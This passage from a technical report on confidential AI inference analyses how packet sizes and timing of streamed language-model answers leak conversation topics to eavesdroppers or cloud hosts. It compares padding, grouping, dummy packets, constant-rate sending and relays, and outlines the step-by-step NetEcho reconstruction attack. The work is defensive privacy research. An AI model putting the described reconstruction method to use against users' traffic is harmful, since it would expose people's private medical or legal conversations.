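which is enough to bury a difference of a few letters. But an observer can add up all the records in an answer. The random parts then partly cancel, and over n tokens the standard deviation of the total is only 10.4 × √n. A systematic difference in token length grows in proportion to n. If answers on one topic use tokens that are half a byte longer on average, the totals develop like this:

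| Tokens | Difference between topics | Noise from padding | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 bytes | 52 bytes | 55% |
| 100 | 50 bytes | 104 bytes | 60% |
| 400 | 200 bytes | 208 bytes | 68% |
| 1,600 | 800 bytes | 416 bytes | 83% |

The last column gives the accuracy of an observer who chooses between two topics using only the total, where chance is 50%. It is calculated for answers with the same number of tokens and leaves out the natural variation between texts, which would lower the accuracy. If a guest sends the same text 100 times with fresh padding, the observer can also average the records for each token across the repeats, which reduces the noise to about one byte.

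Random padding doesn't change the number of records or when they are sent, so the host can still count the tokens and see the bursts that speculative decoding produces.

### Padding to a fixed size

If every record has the same length, the host cannot learn token lengths by averaging. Padding the 45-byte record of a five-byte token to 64 bytes adds 19 bytes, which makes the record 42% longer and increases total traffic, including headers, by 21%. Padding it to 128 bytes adds 83 bytes and nearly doubles the traffic.

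A 64-byte record has room for 24 bytes of text. A few tokens, such as long runs of spaces in code, are longer than that. The server should split each of these over two records, because a single larger record would reveal that the token is long.

According to *NetEcho*, padding is rare in APIs partly because an extra field departs from the format that most client software expects. With TLS 1.3, the server can avoid this problem by appending zeros inside the encrypted record, because the receiving TLS software removes them before the application sees the data.

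Padding to a fixed size still leaves visible how many tokens arrive together, so the protection it gives depends heavily on how much can be inferred from that number. *NetEcho* measured this by training classifiers to pick a conversation's topic from ten possibilities. Some classifiers used both the number of tokens in each group and the tokens' lengths, while others used only the number, which is what perfect padding would leave visible.

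| Service | Medical, with lengths | Medical, without | Legal, with lengths | Legal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% | 72.6% | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| Chatbot on a vLLM server | 91.6% | 77.7% | 89.6% | 64.9% |
| API of a vLLM server | 87.4% | 76.5% | 85.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o's API | 73.0% | 11.0% | 80.7% | 10.1% |

GPT-4o's API sent two tokens at a time in 98% of cases, so without the lengths the classifier could only guess. On the two vLLM servers, which used speculative decoding, the classifier could recognise most topics from the number of tokens per round alone. A company that pads the output of such a server also needs to turn off speculative decoding or hide the number of tokens in each round.

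### Sending tokens in groups

A server that waits for k tokens before sending them delays the first token of each group by

(k − 1) / tokens per second

If a server generates 50 tokens a second and sends them in groups of five, the first token in each group waits 80 milliseconds and the average token waits 40. Few readers would notice this delay. With groups of 25, the first token would wait 480 milliseconds, and the text would appear in jerks twice a second.

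Grouping five tokens into one event saves traffic because they share one JSON wrapper and one set of headers. In the example answer, one group of five makes a 65-byte record. The host learns only each group's combined length, but it still gets 60 of these lengths over the whole answer.

The guest can remove those too by padding every group to 128 bytes, which leaves room for 88 bytes of text where five tokens normally need about 25. The whole answer then takes up 10,380 bytes, 62% less than streaming single tokens with no protection. The overhead of padding looks large mainly when a server pads each token separately.

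The host can still see when each group leaves. If the model uses speculative decoding, predictable text fills a group of five sooner than unusual text does, so the time between groups depends on the content.

### Dummy packets

A server can also mix in dummy packets, which contain no text and are discarded by the client. McDonald and Bar Or prefer this to a fixed schedule because it hides some of the timing without delaying any real token. The dummy packets must have realistic sizes and go through the same encryption as the real records, or an observer could filter them out.

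Dummy packets at random positions share the weakness of random padding, since their number and total size average out over a long answer. *NetEcho* simulated them by copying packets to random places in recorded traffic. Adding up to 20% more packets lowered the accuracy of topic recognition by only about 2% on average. Doubling the number of packets lowered accuracy to 12%, close to chance, for legal questions to DeepSeek's API, but only to 39% for a chatbot that ran on GPT.

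These figures are rough. In one series, the classifier's accuracy was 69% with 1% dummies and 94% with 5%, which suggests that its training was unstable. It is also unclear whether the training traffic contained dummies. A real attacker could collect training traffic, dummies included, from the protected service.

### Constant-rate sending

Under constant-rate sending, the guest sends one fixed-size record at fixed intervals. New text waits for the next scheduled record, and if no text is ready, the guest sends a dummy record. If the schedule starts when the prompt arrives, it hides the delay before the first token as well as the gaps between tokens.

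Delays that follow a fixed rule are safer than delays that merely look natural. Yan and Zhang also tried lower-overhead versions of their prefix-caching defence that imitated the usual spread of waiting times, but these left detectable differences among the longest waits.

Constant-rate sending needs a rate high enough for the busiest moments, which is a serious problem for video but a minor one for text. Sending a 128-byte record every 100 milliseconds lets the guest send up to 880 bytes of text a second, and the example model produces 250. Text waits 50 milliseconds on average. While the answer lasts, this creates the same amount of traffic as padded groups of five, and so less than unprotected streaming.

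Constant-rate sending uses much more data if it must also hide the times when users are active. The guest then has to keep sending between questions, which takes about 150 MB a day for each connected user.

#### The length of the whole answer

The schedule normally stops when the answer ends, so the host can estimate the answer's length by counting records. In the example, it counts 60 records, or six seconds of text. Padding every token to 64 bytes also reveals the length, because the host can divide the total number of bytes by 64 to get the number of tokens.

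To close the gap, the guest also has to round up the total number of records. It could add dummy records until the total reaches the next power of two, so that every answer of 33 to 64 records is sent as 64. If lengths are spread evenly within that range, this adds about a third to the traffic. With a minimum of 16 records and a maximum of 512, the host sees one of six totals, which reveals at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per answer.

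Rounding protects a secret only if all its possible values produce the same rounded total. Suppose an insurer's model takes about 30 records to explain an acceptance and 35 to explain a rejection. A rounding boundary at 32 would separate the two almost perfectly, so the insurer would need to set a minimum of 64 records for this task.

The user does not have to wait for the dummies, since the text arrives before them. But if the user replies while dummies are still going out, the host can tell that the answer has ended. To prevent this, the client would have to hold the reply until the dummies stop. A client that resends the conversation history would also have to pad its uploads.

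The total size reveals much less than the sequence of sizes for a general chatbot, but it can be the main leak for translation or classification.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* tested two defenses that change the text but not the traffic format. Wrapping the user's prompt in extra instructions reduced model-identification accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and varying the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Both also change the answers users get, so they are poor substitutes for padding.

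### Answers without streaming

Microsoft advises users who worry about eavesdroppers to choose services that do not stream. The host can then observe only the total size and the total time.

Rounding the size up adds very little data, since the text of the example answer is only 1,500 bytes. The delay is a bigger problem for human readers. Without streaming, they wait six seconds for the full answer instead of starting to read almost immediately, and rounding the time up to eight seconds adds two more. Programs that need the complete answer before they can use it aren't slowed down when the server stops streaming, so this defence suits classifiers and many agents.

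For the example answer, ignoring queueing and the time to read the prompt, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bytes on the wire | Longest added wait for the first word | What the host can still measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per record | 27,000 | None | Length and time of every token |
| Random padding, as in Cloudflare's examples | 34,900 | None | Number and times of tokens, approximate total length |
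| Tokens padded to 64 bytes | 32,700 | None | Number and times of tokens |
| Groups of five | 6,600 | 80 ms | Combined lengths and times |
| Groups of five, padded to 128 bytes | 10,380 | 80 ms | Number and times of groups |
| Two dummies for every token | 81,000 | None | Lengths and times, mixed with noise |
| A 128-byte record every 100 ms, total rounded to 64 | 11,072 | 100 ms | The rounded total |
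| No streaming | About 1,600 | 6 s | Total length and total time |

### Differentially private shaping

Traffic shaping can also loosely follow the amount of data waiting to be sent instead of ignoring it. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) does this with differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn from a noisy measurement. The limit has two parameters, ε and δ. Roughly, seeing the shaped traffic can change an observer's odds on which of two similar streams was sent by a factor of at most e^ε, except with a small probability δ.

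The system puts outgoing data in a queue and repeats three steps at fixed intervals:

1. It measures the length of the queue and adds a random number from a normal distribution.
2. It prepares to send that many bytes. If the queue holds fewer, it makes up the difference with dummy bytes, and if the queue holds more, the rest waits.
3. It passes the bytes on for encryption and sending.

The noise has the standard deviation

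σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 × ln(1.25 / δ))

where Δ is the largest difference, in bytes, between two streams that should look alike within a chosen time window. The system drops any data that has waited longer than the window, because the proof requires that differences in the queue don't build up.

Each interval gives the observer another noisy measurement, so the protection weakens as a stream goes on. With one-second intervals and ε = 1 over five seconds, Sabzi and colleagues calculate a total ε of 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. An ε of 8.92 allows the observer's odds to shift by a factor of about 7,500.

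In practice, much weaker settings stopped the attacks that Sabzi and colleagues tested. Their best classifier recognised unprotected videos with 99% accuracy. Constant-rate sending reduced its accuracy to 2.5%, which is chance for 40 videos, and the shaper also defeated the classifier at ε = 200. They acknowledge that an ε this large offers no meaningful guarantee, so a better classifier might succeed.

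For small web objects of 1.4 KB, average response times were 30, 51 and 77 milliseconds at intervals of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds. The tests covered only video and web pages, but the formula can be used to roughly estimate the overhead for streamed text. If Δ is 500 bytes, the interval is 100 milliseconds, ε is 1 per interval and δ is one in a million, the noise has a standard deviation of 2,650 bytes, while the model produces 25 bytes of text per interval. The shaper would send an average of about 1,060 dummy bytes per interval, eight times the size of the constant-rate record, and would send nothing in nearly half of the intervals.

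Constant-rate sending therefore uses less bandwidth and is safer for a single conversation. Differential privacy makes more sense when many users share one encrypted tunnel, because the noise does not grow with the number of users. For 100 users, constant-rate sending would take 12,800 bytes per interval even if most of them were idle, while the shaper would send whatever text they had plus the same 1,060 bytes. A gateway or something similar at the far end would have to separate the users' traffic.

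### Whisper Leak's tests of three defences

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouping and dummy packets against their attack, which looks for conversations about money laundering. *Whisper Leak* gives these AUPRC scores for classifiers that used both sizes and times:

| Defence | Service | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
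| Dummy packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

To test padding, they recorded traffic from the service with and without the new field, and they simulated the other two defenses by altering existing recordings. They attribute the leakage that remained after padding to timing and cumulative sizes, which fits the calculation above.

GPT-4o mini is close to a worst case. McDonald and Bar Or featured it because it was highly exposed and the defences protected it unusually poorly, for reasons they could not explain. Grouping tokens had a much larger effect on most of the other models they tried, and they conclude that groups of five or more remove most of the risk. The evidence from services that actually group tokens is less reassuring, since Qwen2.5's grouping did little to hide the topic. One possible reason is that the simulation used groups of equal size, while a real server's groups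 may vary with the text.

Dummy packets also protected some models more than others. When the classifier used only packet sizes, its score fell from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 and from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini, but did not fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it used only packet times, most scores fell by three to eight points. The dummy packets doubled or tripled the volume of traffic.

#### Whether the remaining risk is practical

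McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes the attack no longer a practical risk with current techniques. Microsoft takes the same view of its own service. The attack still scored 92.9% with padding, which may seem too high to support this view, since it scored 91.2% against unprotected Claude 3 Haiku.

*Whisper Leak* gives no precision figures for the protected services, but a close substitute is its main-experiment result for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini before any padding, where the best score was 93.4%. With one target conversation among 10,000 others and a recall of 50%, the projected precision was 0.4%, so about 249 of every 250 alarms would be false. At that recall, the attack would be close to useless for finding a rare topic in the traffic of a large public chatbot.

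The same figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.2% of unrelated conversations. Its precision would be about 29% with 100 unrelated conversations for each target, and about 80% with 10. The judgement that the attack is impractical is therefore right for mass surveillance but may be wrong for a confidential VM that serves one law firm or clinic, where a sensitive topic can come up every day.

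### NetEcho's attack on partly defended services

*NetEcho*, from October 2025, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It examines seven common ways of deploying a language model and finds only one fully defended. In the other six, it reports recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation.

The attacker is a network eavesdropper with an account on the same service. The attack proceeds as follows:

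1. The attacker sends thousands of questions, saves the answers with their traffic, and trains a classifier to recognise topics.
2. For a victim's traffic, the attacker retrieves the saved conversations whose traffic looks most similar.
3. A local language model writes a likely answer, using the retrieved conversations as examples. At each step, the attacker allows only tokens that fit the observed length. If the observer knows only the length of a group, the last token must bring the group to that total.
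4. A reasoning model guesses the user's prompt from the reconstructed answer and the most similar saved prompts.
5. The attacker sends the guessed prompts to the service and compares the resulting traffic with the victim's. The best guesses join the saved examples, and the process repeats up to three times.

The last step partly answers Cloudflare's objection that an attacker using the earlier attack cannot check a guess. Many wrong guesses will not produce similar traffic, although some may.

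The table shows how closely the reconstructed answers matched the real ones. Each figure is the average of three similarity measures, which compare characters, words and meaning.

| Deployment | How text reached the user | Medical answers | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Single tokens | 65% | 91% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 58% | 80% |
| GPT-4o's API | Usually two tokens per packet | 65% | 64% |
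| Another company's chatbot on GPT-4o | Single tokens | 87% | 87% |
| Chatbot on a vLLM server with padding | Single tokens, padding removed | 67% | 95% |
| API of a vLLM server | One packet per round of speculative decoding | 56% | 78% |
| OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own chatbots | Grouped and padded | Not attacked | Not attacked |

The last row covers the chatbots that combine grouping with padding. An eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes, so *NetEcho* classed these chatbots as protected and left them out of the attack. Its results therefore do not show how well the combination works.

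Two of the other deployments had a defence, but it did not cover the observed link. The model's server grouped or padded its output, but the chatbot's web server then unpacked it and sent the tokens on one by one. The result for GPT-4o's API is also probably out of date. *NetEcho* names Cloudflare as the only API provider known to pad its answers, although OpenAI had added its obfuscation field two months earlier.

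#### What 70% means

The 70% is an average similarity score, not the share of facts an eavesdropper learns. An attack counts as a success if the average score for prompt and answer is at least 50%, and 95% of the attacks reached that threshold. It is easy to reach here because many of the conversations resemble one another. The medical questions, for instance, all follow a template that asks which disease on a list fits the symptoms.

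*NetEcho* also gives the scores of the conversations that the attacker retrieved in the second step, before reconstructing anything. Averaged over all six deployments, the comparison is:

| | Retrieved conversations | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |

The overall average rises from about 60% to 71%, so most of the score comes from finding a similar conversation, which mainly requires recognising the topic. The reconstruction adds most for legal answers, where the rise from 63% to 83% shows that the lengths reveal much of the actual wording.

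The attack took only $55 in API fees for 1,200 conversations and several days on two graphics cards. *NetEcho* and *Whisper Leak* disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different conditions. *Whisper Leak* tested padding already in place on the link it watched and looked for a rare topic, while *NetEcho* attacked traffic without effective padding in two fields that the attacker had already sampled heavily.

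### Defending against the host

Nobody appears to have tested these defences against the host of a confidential VM. Several of them need changes to work against such a host, because their designers trusted the machine that does the padding.

#### Padding inside the guest

To hide the sizes of its answers from the host, the guest has to pad them before it encrypts them. Cloudflare offers a proxy, AI Gateway, that pads answers from any provider on their way to the user. An eavesdropper near the user sees the padded traffic, but the host still sees the original sizes because the answers leave the provider's machine before the proxy pads them.

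Inside the guest, padding should be the last step before encryption. If a model server pads its output and a web server in the same guest unpacks it, as in the chatbots that *NetEcho* attacked, the host sees single tokens again. If the user's device adds its own layer of encryption inside TLS, the padding should go in that inner layer, because the TLS connection may end at a gateway.

The guest cannot disguise the size of a prompt that has already arrived. The user's software has to pad prompts and attachments itself.

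#### What attestation can prove

An attestation report is good evidence of padding only if the measurement covers the program's settings as well as its code, because a program that can pad may have padding switched off. For example, one option in a request to OpenAI disables its padding field. The user also needs a way to know which measurement belongs to a version that pads, such as code published by the provider.

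Users can partly check padding from the sizes and times of the records they receive, unlike most of what happens in a guest. They cannot check what the host sees on the disk or on the link to the GPU.

#### The host's control over timing

A constant schedule depends on a timer, but the host decides when the guest's processors run, so records can be sent late. A late record reveals nothing about the text if the delay is unrelated to it. However, the guest may take longer to prepare a record full of text than an empty one, which would make the sending time depend on the content.

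Sabzi and colleagues prevent this by reserving a fixed time for each step, 6 milliseconds to prepare the data and 1 millisecond to pass it on. If the program finishes early, it sleeps until the time is up. They concede that the longest a step can take is hard to determine on ordinary computers, and that an overrun breaks the guarantee. They also assume that attackers cannot reach the machine that shapes the traffic.

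A hostile host violates that assumption in two ways. It can pause the guest to cause overruns, and it can see when a virtual processor goes to sleep, which reveals how long the preparation took. A guest could counter the second problem by keeping the processor busy until the time is up, though this would occupy a core. After a pause, the guest should skip the slots it missed. If it sent extra records to clear its backlog, their number would reveal how much text was waiting.

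Even a perfect sending schedule hides only the network traffic. The host might still learn from the timing of GPU transfers when an answer actually ended. To hide that, the model would have to keep generating tokens until it reached the rounded length. Rounding up to the next power of two would then take about a third more GPU time for the average answer, which costs far more than the extra bandwidth. On a busy server, other users' requests in the same batch would partly hide when an answer ended, without the extra GPU time.

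## Relays, and what confidential AI services promise about metadata

Padding and grouping make traffic harder to interpret, but a host that carries users' direct connections still sees the network address each conversation comes from. An Oblivious HTTP relay hides that address. The host may still recognise a conversation about money laundering, but it can no longer use the address to identify the user.

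### How a relay splits knowledge

Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, define a protocol that puts an independent relay between the user and the service. The service runs a gateway that holds the decryption key. In a confidential service the gateway belongs inside the guest, where attestation can tie its public key to the software the user expects. A request then takes this route:

1. The user's device encrypts the whole HTTP request with the gateway's public key.
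2. It sends the result to the relay over an ordinary HTTPS connection.
3. The relay removes the HTTPS layer, finds only ciphertext underneath, and forwards it to the gateway over a separate HTTPS connection.
4. The gateway decrypts the request and passes it to the model.
5. The answer comes back the same way, under a key that only the gateway and the user's device can derive.

| | User's address | Sizes and times | Prompt and answer |
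|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Host | No | Yes | No |
| Guest | No | Yes | Yes |

The device generates new key material for every request, so the gateway can't use it to link two requests from the same person. The relay can also send many users' requests over one connection, which makes it harder for the host to separate them.

The weak point is what the relay can see (middle column). With common cipher choices, encryption adds a constant 55 bytes to a request (7 for a header, 32 for the device's one-off public key and 16 for the authentication tag), so the relay can subtract these to find the size of the prompt. Thomson and Wood warn that a malicious relay is better placed for traffic analysis than a network eavesdropper, because the user's HTTPS connection ends at the relay and it can see where each message starts and stops. The relay also knows which service each address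 is using. If the guest doesn't pad its answers, the relay has both the user's address and a traffic pattern that may reveal the topic.

### Streaming through a relay

In the original protocol, the device can't decrypt any of an answer until all of it has arrived, which rules out streaming. *Chunked Oblivious HTTP Messages* (Pauly and Thomson, 2026) defines a variant that encrypts a message in separate chunks. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026) announces the variant's approval as a proposed internet standard and reports that Apple already uses it for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models.

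The relay can read the number in front of each chunk, which gives the length of the ciphertext that follows. (A zero marks the last chunk, which runs to the end of the message.) With AES-GCM, the ciphertext is 16 bytes longer than the text. Suppose a server puts each token of "I need more details about your rash." in its own chunk, using the JSON format from the earlier examples. Not counting a few constant bytes of inner formatting, the chunks are 40, 44, 44, 47, 45, 44, 44 and 40 bytes long. The relay can subtract 39 from each to get 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, the same token lengths that an eavesdropper gets from TLS records.

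The host can also learn the chunk lengths. If the relay's HTTPS connection ends at a load balancer outside the guest, the operator can read them directly. If it ends inside the guest, the host sees TLS records that are longer than the chunks by a nearly constant amount. This follows from the format, although none of the attacks described above targeted chunked Oblivious HTTP.

Pauly and Thomson recommend a header that signals the relay to forward each piece of the message as it arrives. A relay that ignored the header and held the answer back would hide the timing from an eavesdropper near the user, but not from the host, which handles the answer first. The same applies to any padding the relay adds.

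The guest therefore has to do the padding. Binary HTTP, the encoding inside the encryption, allows padding only at the end of a message. That disguises the total length but not the length of each chunk, so the server has to pad the individual events. It can't use empty chunks as dummy messages, because the receiver must treat an empty chunk as an error unless it is the last one. A dummy needs some content that the user's software will discard.

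Chunking can also let the gateway measure the round-trip time to the user, which gives a rough idea of distance, if the device sends part of its request after receiving part of the answer. An ordinary chat message avoids this because the device sends it in one piece. Pauly and Thomson advise applications that need back-and-forth exchanges within a request to use a different protocol.

### What the host loses

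A relay makes recognising a topic less useful to the host, but no harder. The host can't attach a name to an alarm. It also can't count alarms per user, so it loses the precision it would gain by flagging only people who set off the classifier twice.

Targeting a particular user also becomes harder. An operator that wants to watch one journalist can't tell which requests are hers, so it can't delay everyone else's traffic to make hers run alone. It can still measure total demand and look for topics across all users.

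The relay hides only the user's network address. If the host reconstructs part of an answer that contains the user's name, the relay does not keep the user anonymous. The host may also be able to link the turns of a conversation by the growing size of the uploads, as it could behind any gateway.

### How users can lose their anonymity

A relay hides a person only among the other people using it. If a service's only customer is a clinic with six doctors, the host knows that each request comes from one of the six, and late at night there may be only one on duty.

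Someone who can observe both sides of the relay can also match what goes in with what comes out. If *r* requests pass through each second and the observer can predict the relay's delay to within *w* seconds, about

*r* × *w*

other requests fit the same window. At 1,000 requests a second and an uncertainty of 50 milliseconds, that is 50 requests. At one request a minute, it is almost always none. Thomson and Wood accordingly favour relays that carry a lot of traffic. They also suggest that a relay could delay requests, provided users know about it.

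Neither measure works as well for streamed answers. The relay passes the ciphertext on unchanged, so an unpadded answer has the same sequence of chunk lengths on both sides of the relay. Few answers would share a sequence of 300 lengths, so anyone with records from both sides could probably match them. The host sees only its own side and would need records of the other from the user's internet provider or employer. But if the host's operator also runs the data centre that houses the relay, it could collect both sides itself.

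The host's operator might also be able to mark a user's traffic. If the user's assistant automatically summarises incoming email, the operator could send the user a message of an unusual length and watch for an upload of matching size at the host. This attack is hypothetical, and the user's software could prevent it by padding uploads.

Login data can reveal who sent a request through a relay, without any traffic analysis. Thomson and Wood point out that cookies and credentials inside a request let the server link it to other requests. With a confidential VM, who can see this data depends on where the service checks it. If the guest checks it, the host never sees the account name. If a billing system outside the guest checks an API key first, that system's operator knows which customer sent each request.

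The service could also single out a user by giving that person's device a different public key from everyone else's. Many users therefore need to share each key. This is a problem for confidential services in which each guest generates its own key, because the choice of guest then divides users into smaller groups.

Finally, the relay and the host's operator can compare logs. Thomson and Wood require different organisations to run the relay and the gateway, but cryptography doesn't prevent those organisations from cooperating, and a government could order both to hand over their records.

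### Apple's tokens and Google's relay

Apple has to check that a device may use Private Cloud Compute without learning whose device it is. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works, based on reverse-engineering the software on Apple's devices. An identity service knows who the user is, but it signs a long-lived token without seeing its contents (a blind signature), so it can't recognise the token later. The device exchanges this token through the relay for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request.

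Dittmar and colleagues found a weakness in how Apple derives the one-time tokens. Each contains a hash of the long-lived token and a random value called a salt, so anyone who has the one-time token, the long-lived token and the salt can tell which requests belong together. Apple gives all three only to the machine that processes the request. That machine could link a device's requests, but the tokens would not reveal the owner's name. Apple also chooses machines at random, which makes any one machine less likely to receive many requests from the same device. The researchers add that the arrangement depends on Apple and the relay operator not exchanging address data.

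Google's Private AI Compute also uses a relay to hide addresses. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that timing differences in the relay could unmask users under particular conditions, but rates the exploitability as low. Google replied that the risk is theoretical because traffic from many users adds enough noise to make requests hard to match. Thomson and Wood make the same argument for busy relays, but it is weaker when traffic is light.

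The timing leak matters more than its rating suggests because it weakens the hiding of users' addresses. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google, acting as a whole organisation, could still expose their data. In that case, they write, only the hiding of addresses would protect a particular user from being targeted.

### What providers and authorities state

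Of the documents compared here, only Cohere's lists traffic metadata as a separate risk. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers its Model Vault Encrypted service, promises that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read prompts or answers. It lists observation of timing, sizes and the model a customer calls among the remaining risks.

Cohere uses Oblivious HTTP to keep requests encrypted until they reach the protected environment, but it does not name an independent relay. Without one, the encryption hides the prompt but not the customer's IP address. Each customer also gets dedicated machines, which keeps other customers' programs away from the data but removes traffic that might have obscured the customer's own traffic patterns.

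NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* promises that people with privileged access to the infrastructure shouldn't see model weights, keys or decrypted memory. It excludes "side channels" without defining them and doesn't list traffic metadata separately. A broad definition would include record lengths, but a customer could easily take the term to mean only attacks on the processor.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network resource outside the protected environment. They discuss cache attacks, unencrypted name lookups and attempts to impersonate one end of a TLS connection, but not packet sizes, timing or padding. They present their list as an overview of major threats rather than a full security review, so the omission doesn't mean they consider metadata harmless.

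*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential inference on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, is less consistent about metadata. It begins by saying that a cloud host can violate a user's privacy by examining the virtual machine's memory or analysing its network traffic. But its security analysis excludes side channels, and its section on network interception covers only encryption and substituted keys.

*OpenPcc* routes traffic through a third-party relay. But the device attaches its public key to each encrypted request and reuses the session key for as long as the attestation token is valid, typically about five minutes. If the public key also stays the same during that time, as the design implies, the system that routes the requests can link them, though it still would not know the user's address. Oblivious HTTP avoids this linking by requiring new key material for each request.

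ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, gives the most cautious advice. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) tells customers not to rely on the technology if they consider the cloud provider potentially hostile. It advises them instead to switch to a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a place they control. ANSSI also tells customers to encrypt all network and disk traffic that leaves the virtual machine, but it doesn't mention the size or timing of that traffic.

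A customer who follows this advice has less reason to worry about metadata, because the host is no longer an adversary. But ANSSI's main concern is an administrator who carries out active, targeted attacks. Logging packet sizes is passive. An ordinary provider might do it for maintenance or billing, and someone could analyse the logs years later.

For examples of realistic attacks on such systems, ANSSI also points readers to an outside audit of Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits completed the audit in August 2025.

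*What About Side-Channels?* (Drean, 2025), a post by a co-founder of the confidential AI company Tinfoil, focuses on leaks through processor hardware. In a footnote, Drean calls system-level leaks a separate matter that is easier to address, and adds that providers should still address them. Drean argues that hardware attacks need thousands of samples, and that rate limits can keep an attacker from collecting them. Rate limits don't give the same protection against leaks through traffic metadata, because one streamed answer can contain hundreds of record lengths.

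### Whether a confidentiality promise should cover metadata

Cohere's approach treats metadata as a residual risk that a provider should disclose. The best argument for it is that encryption doesn't hide everything about a message. Under the standard definition, encryption is secure if an attacker can't tell apart the encrypted versions of two messages *of equal length*, so secure encryption can still reveal length. The host also needs addresses to deliver packets, and hiding when a user is active would mean sending data all day. A provider therefore can't honestly promise that the host learns nothing, but it can promise that the host can't read the prompt, and attestation gives users a way to check the software behind that promise.

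Without a published test from the host's position, a provider could also reasonably call the risk plausible but unmeasured.

The opposing view is that a confidentiality promise has to cover metadata when metadata reveals the content. A patient who asks about a disease wants to keep the disease secret, and doesn't care whether the operator learned it by reading memory or from record lengths. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that personal data "must never be available to anyone other than the user". Read literally, that wording would rule out letting the host infer the subject of a prompt.

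This argument is stronger for confidential VMs than for ordinary services. Customers pay for confidential VMs because they don't trust the host, and the host is the one party that always carries the traffic. Several companies that never promised to keep prompts from their own operators, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have treated packet sizes as a vulnerability and added padding. It would be odd for a service with a stronger promise to do less. Customers also can't pad the answers themselves.

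A service has little excuse for leaving the lengths of single tokens out of its confidentiality promise, because a guest can hide them with little overhead by sending padded groups. The existence of a connection, the time of day and the total volume of traffic reveal less about the text and require much more overhead to hide, so a service can reasonably disclose that they are exposed.

A provider could also state the limit as a number, such as at most 2.6 bits per answer for a fixed schedule with six possible lengths, provided the host can't disturb the timing in a way that depends on the content. Customers could then judge whether that is acceptable for their use.
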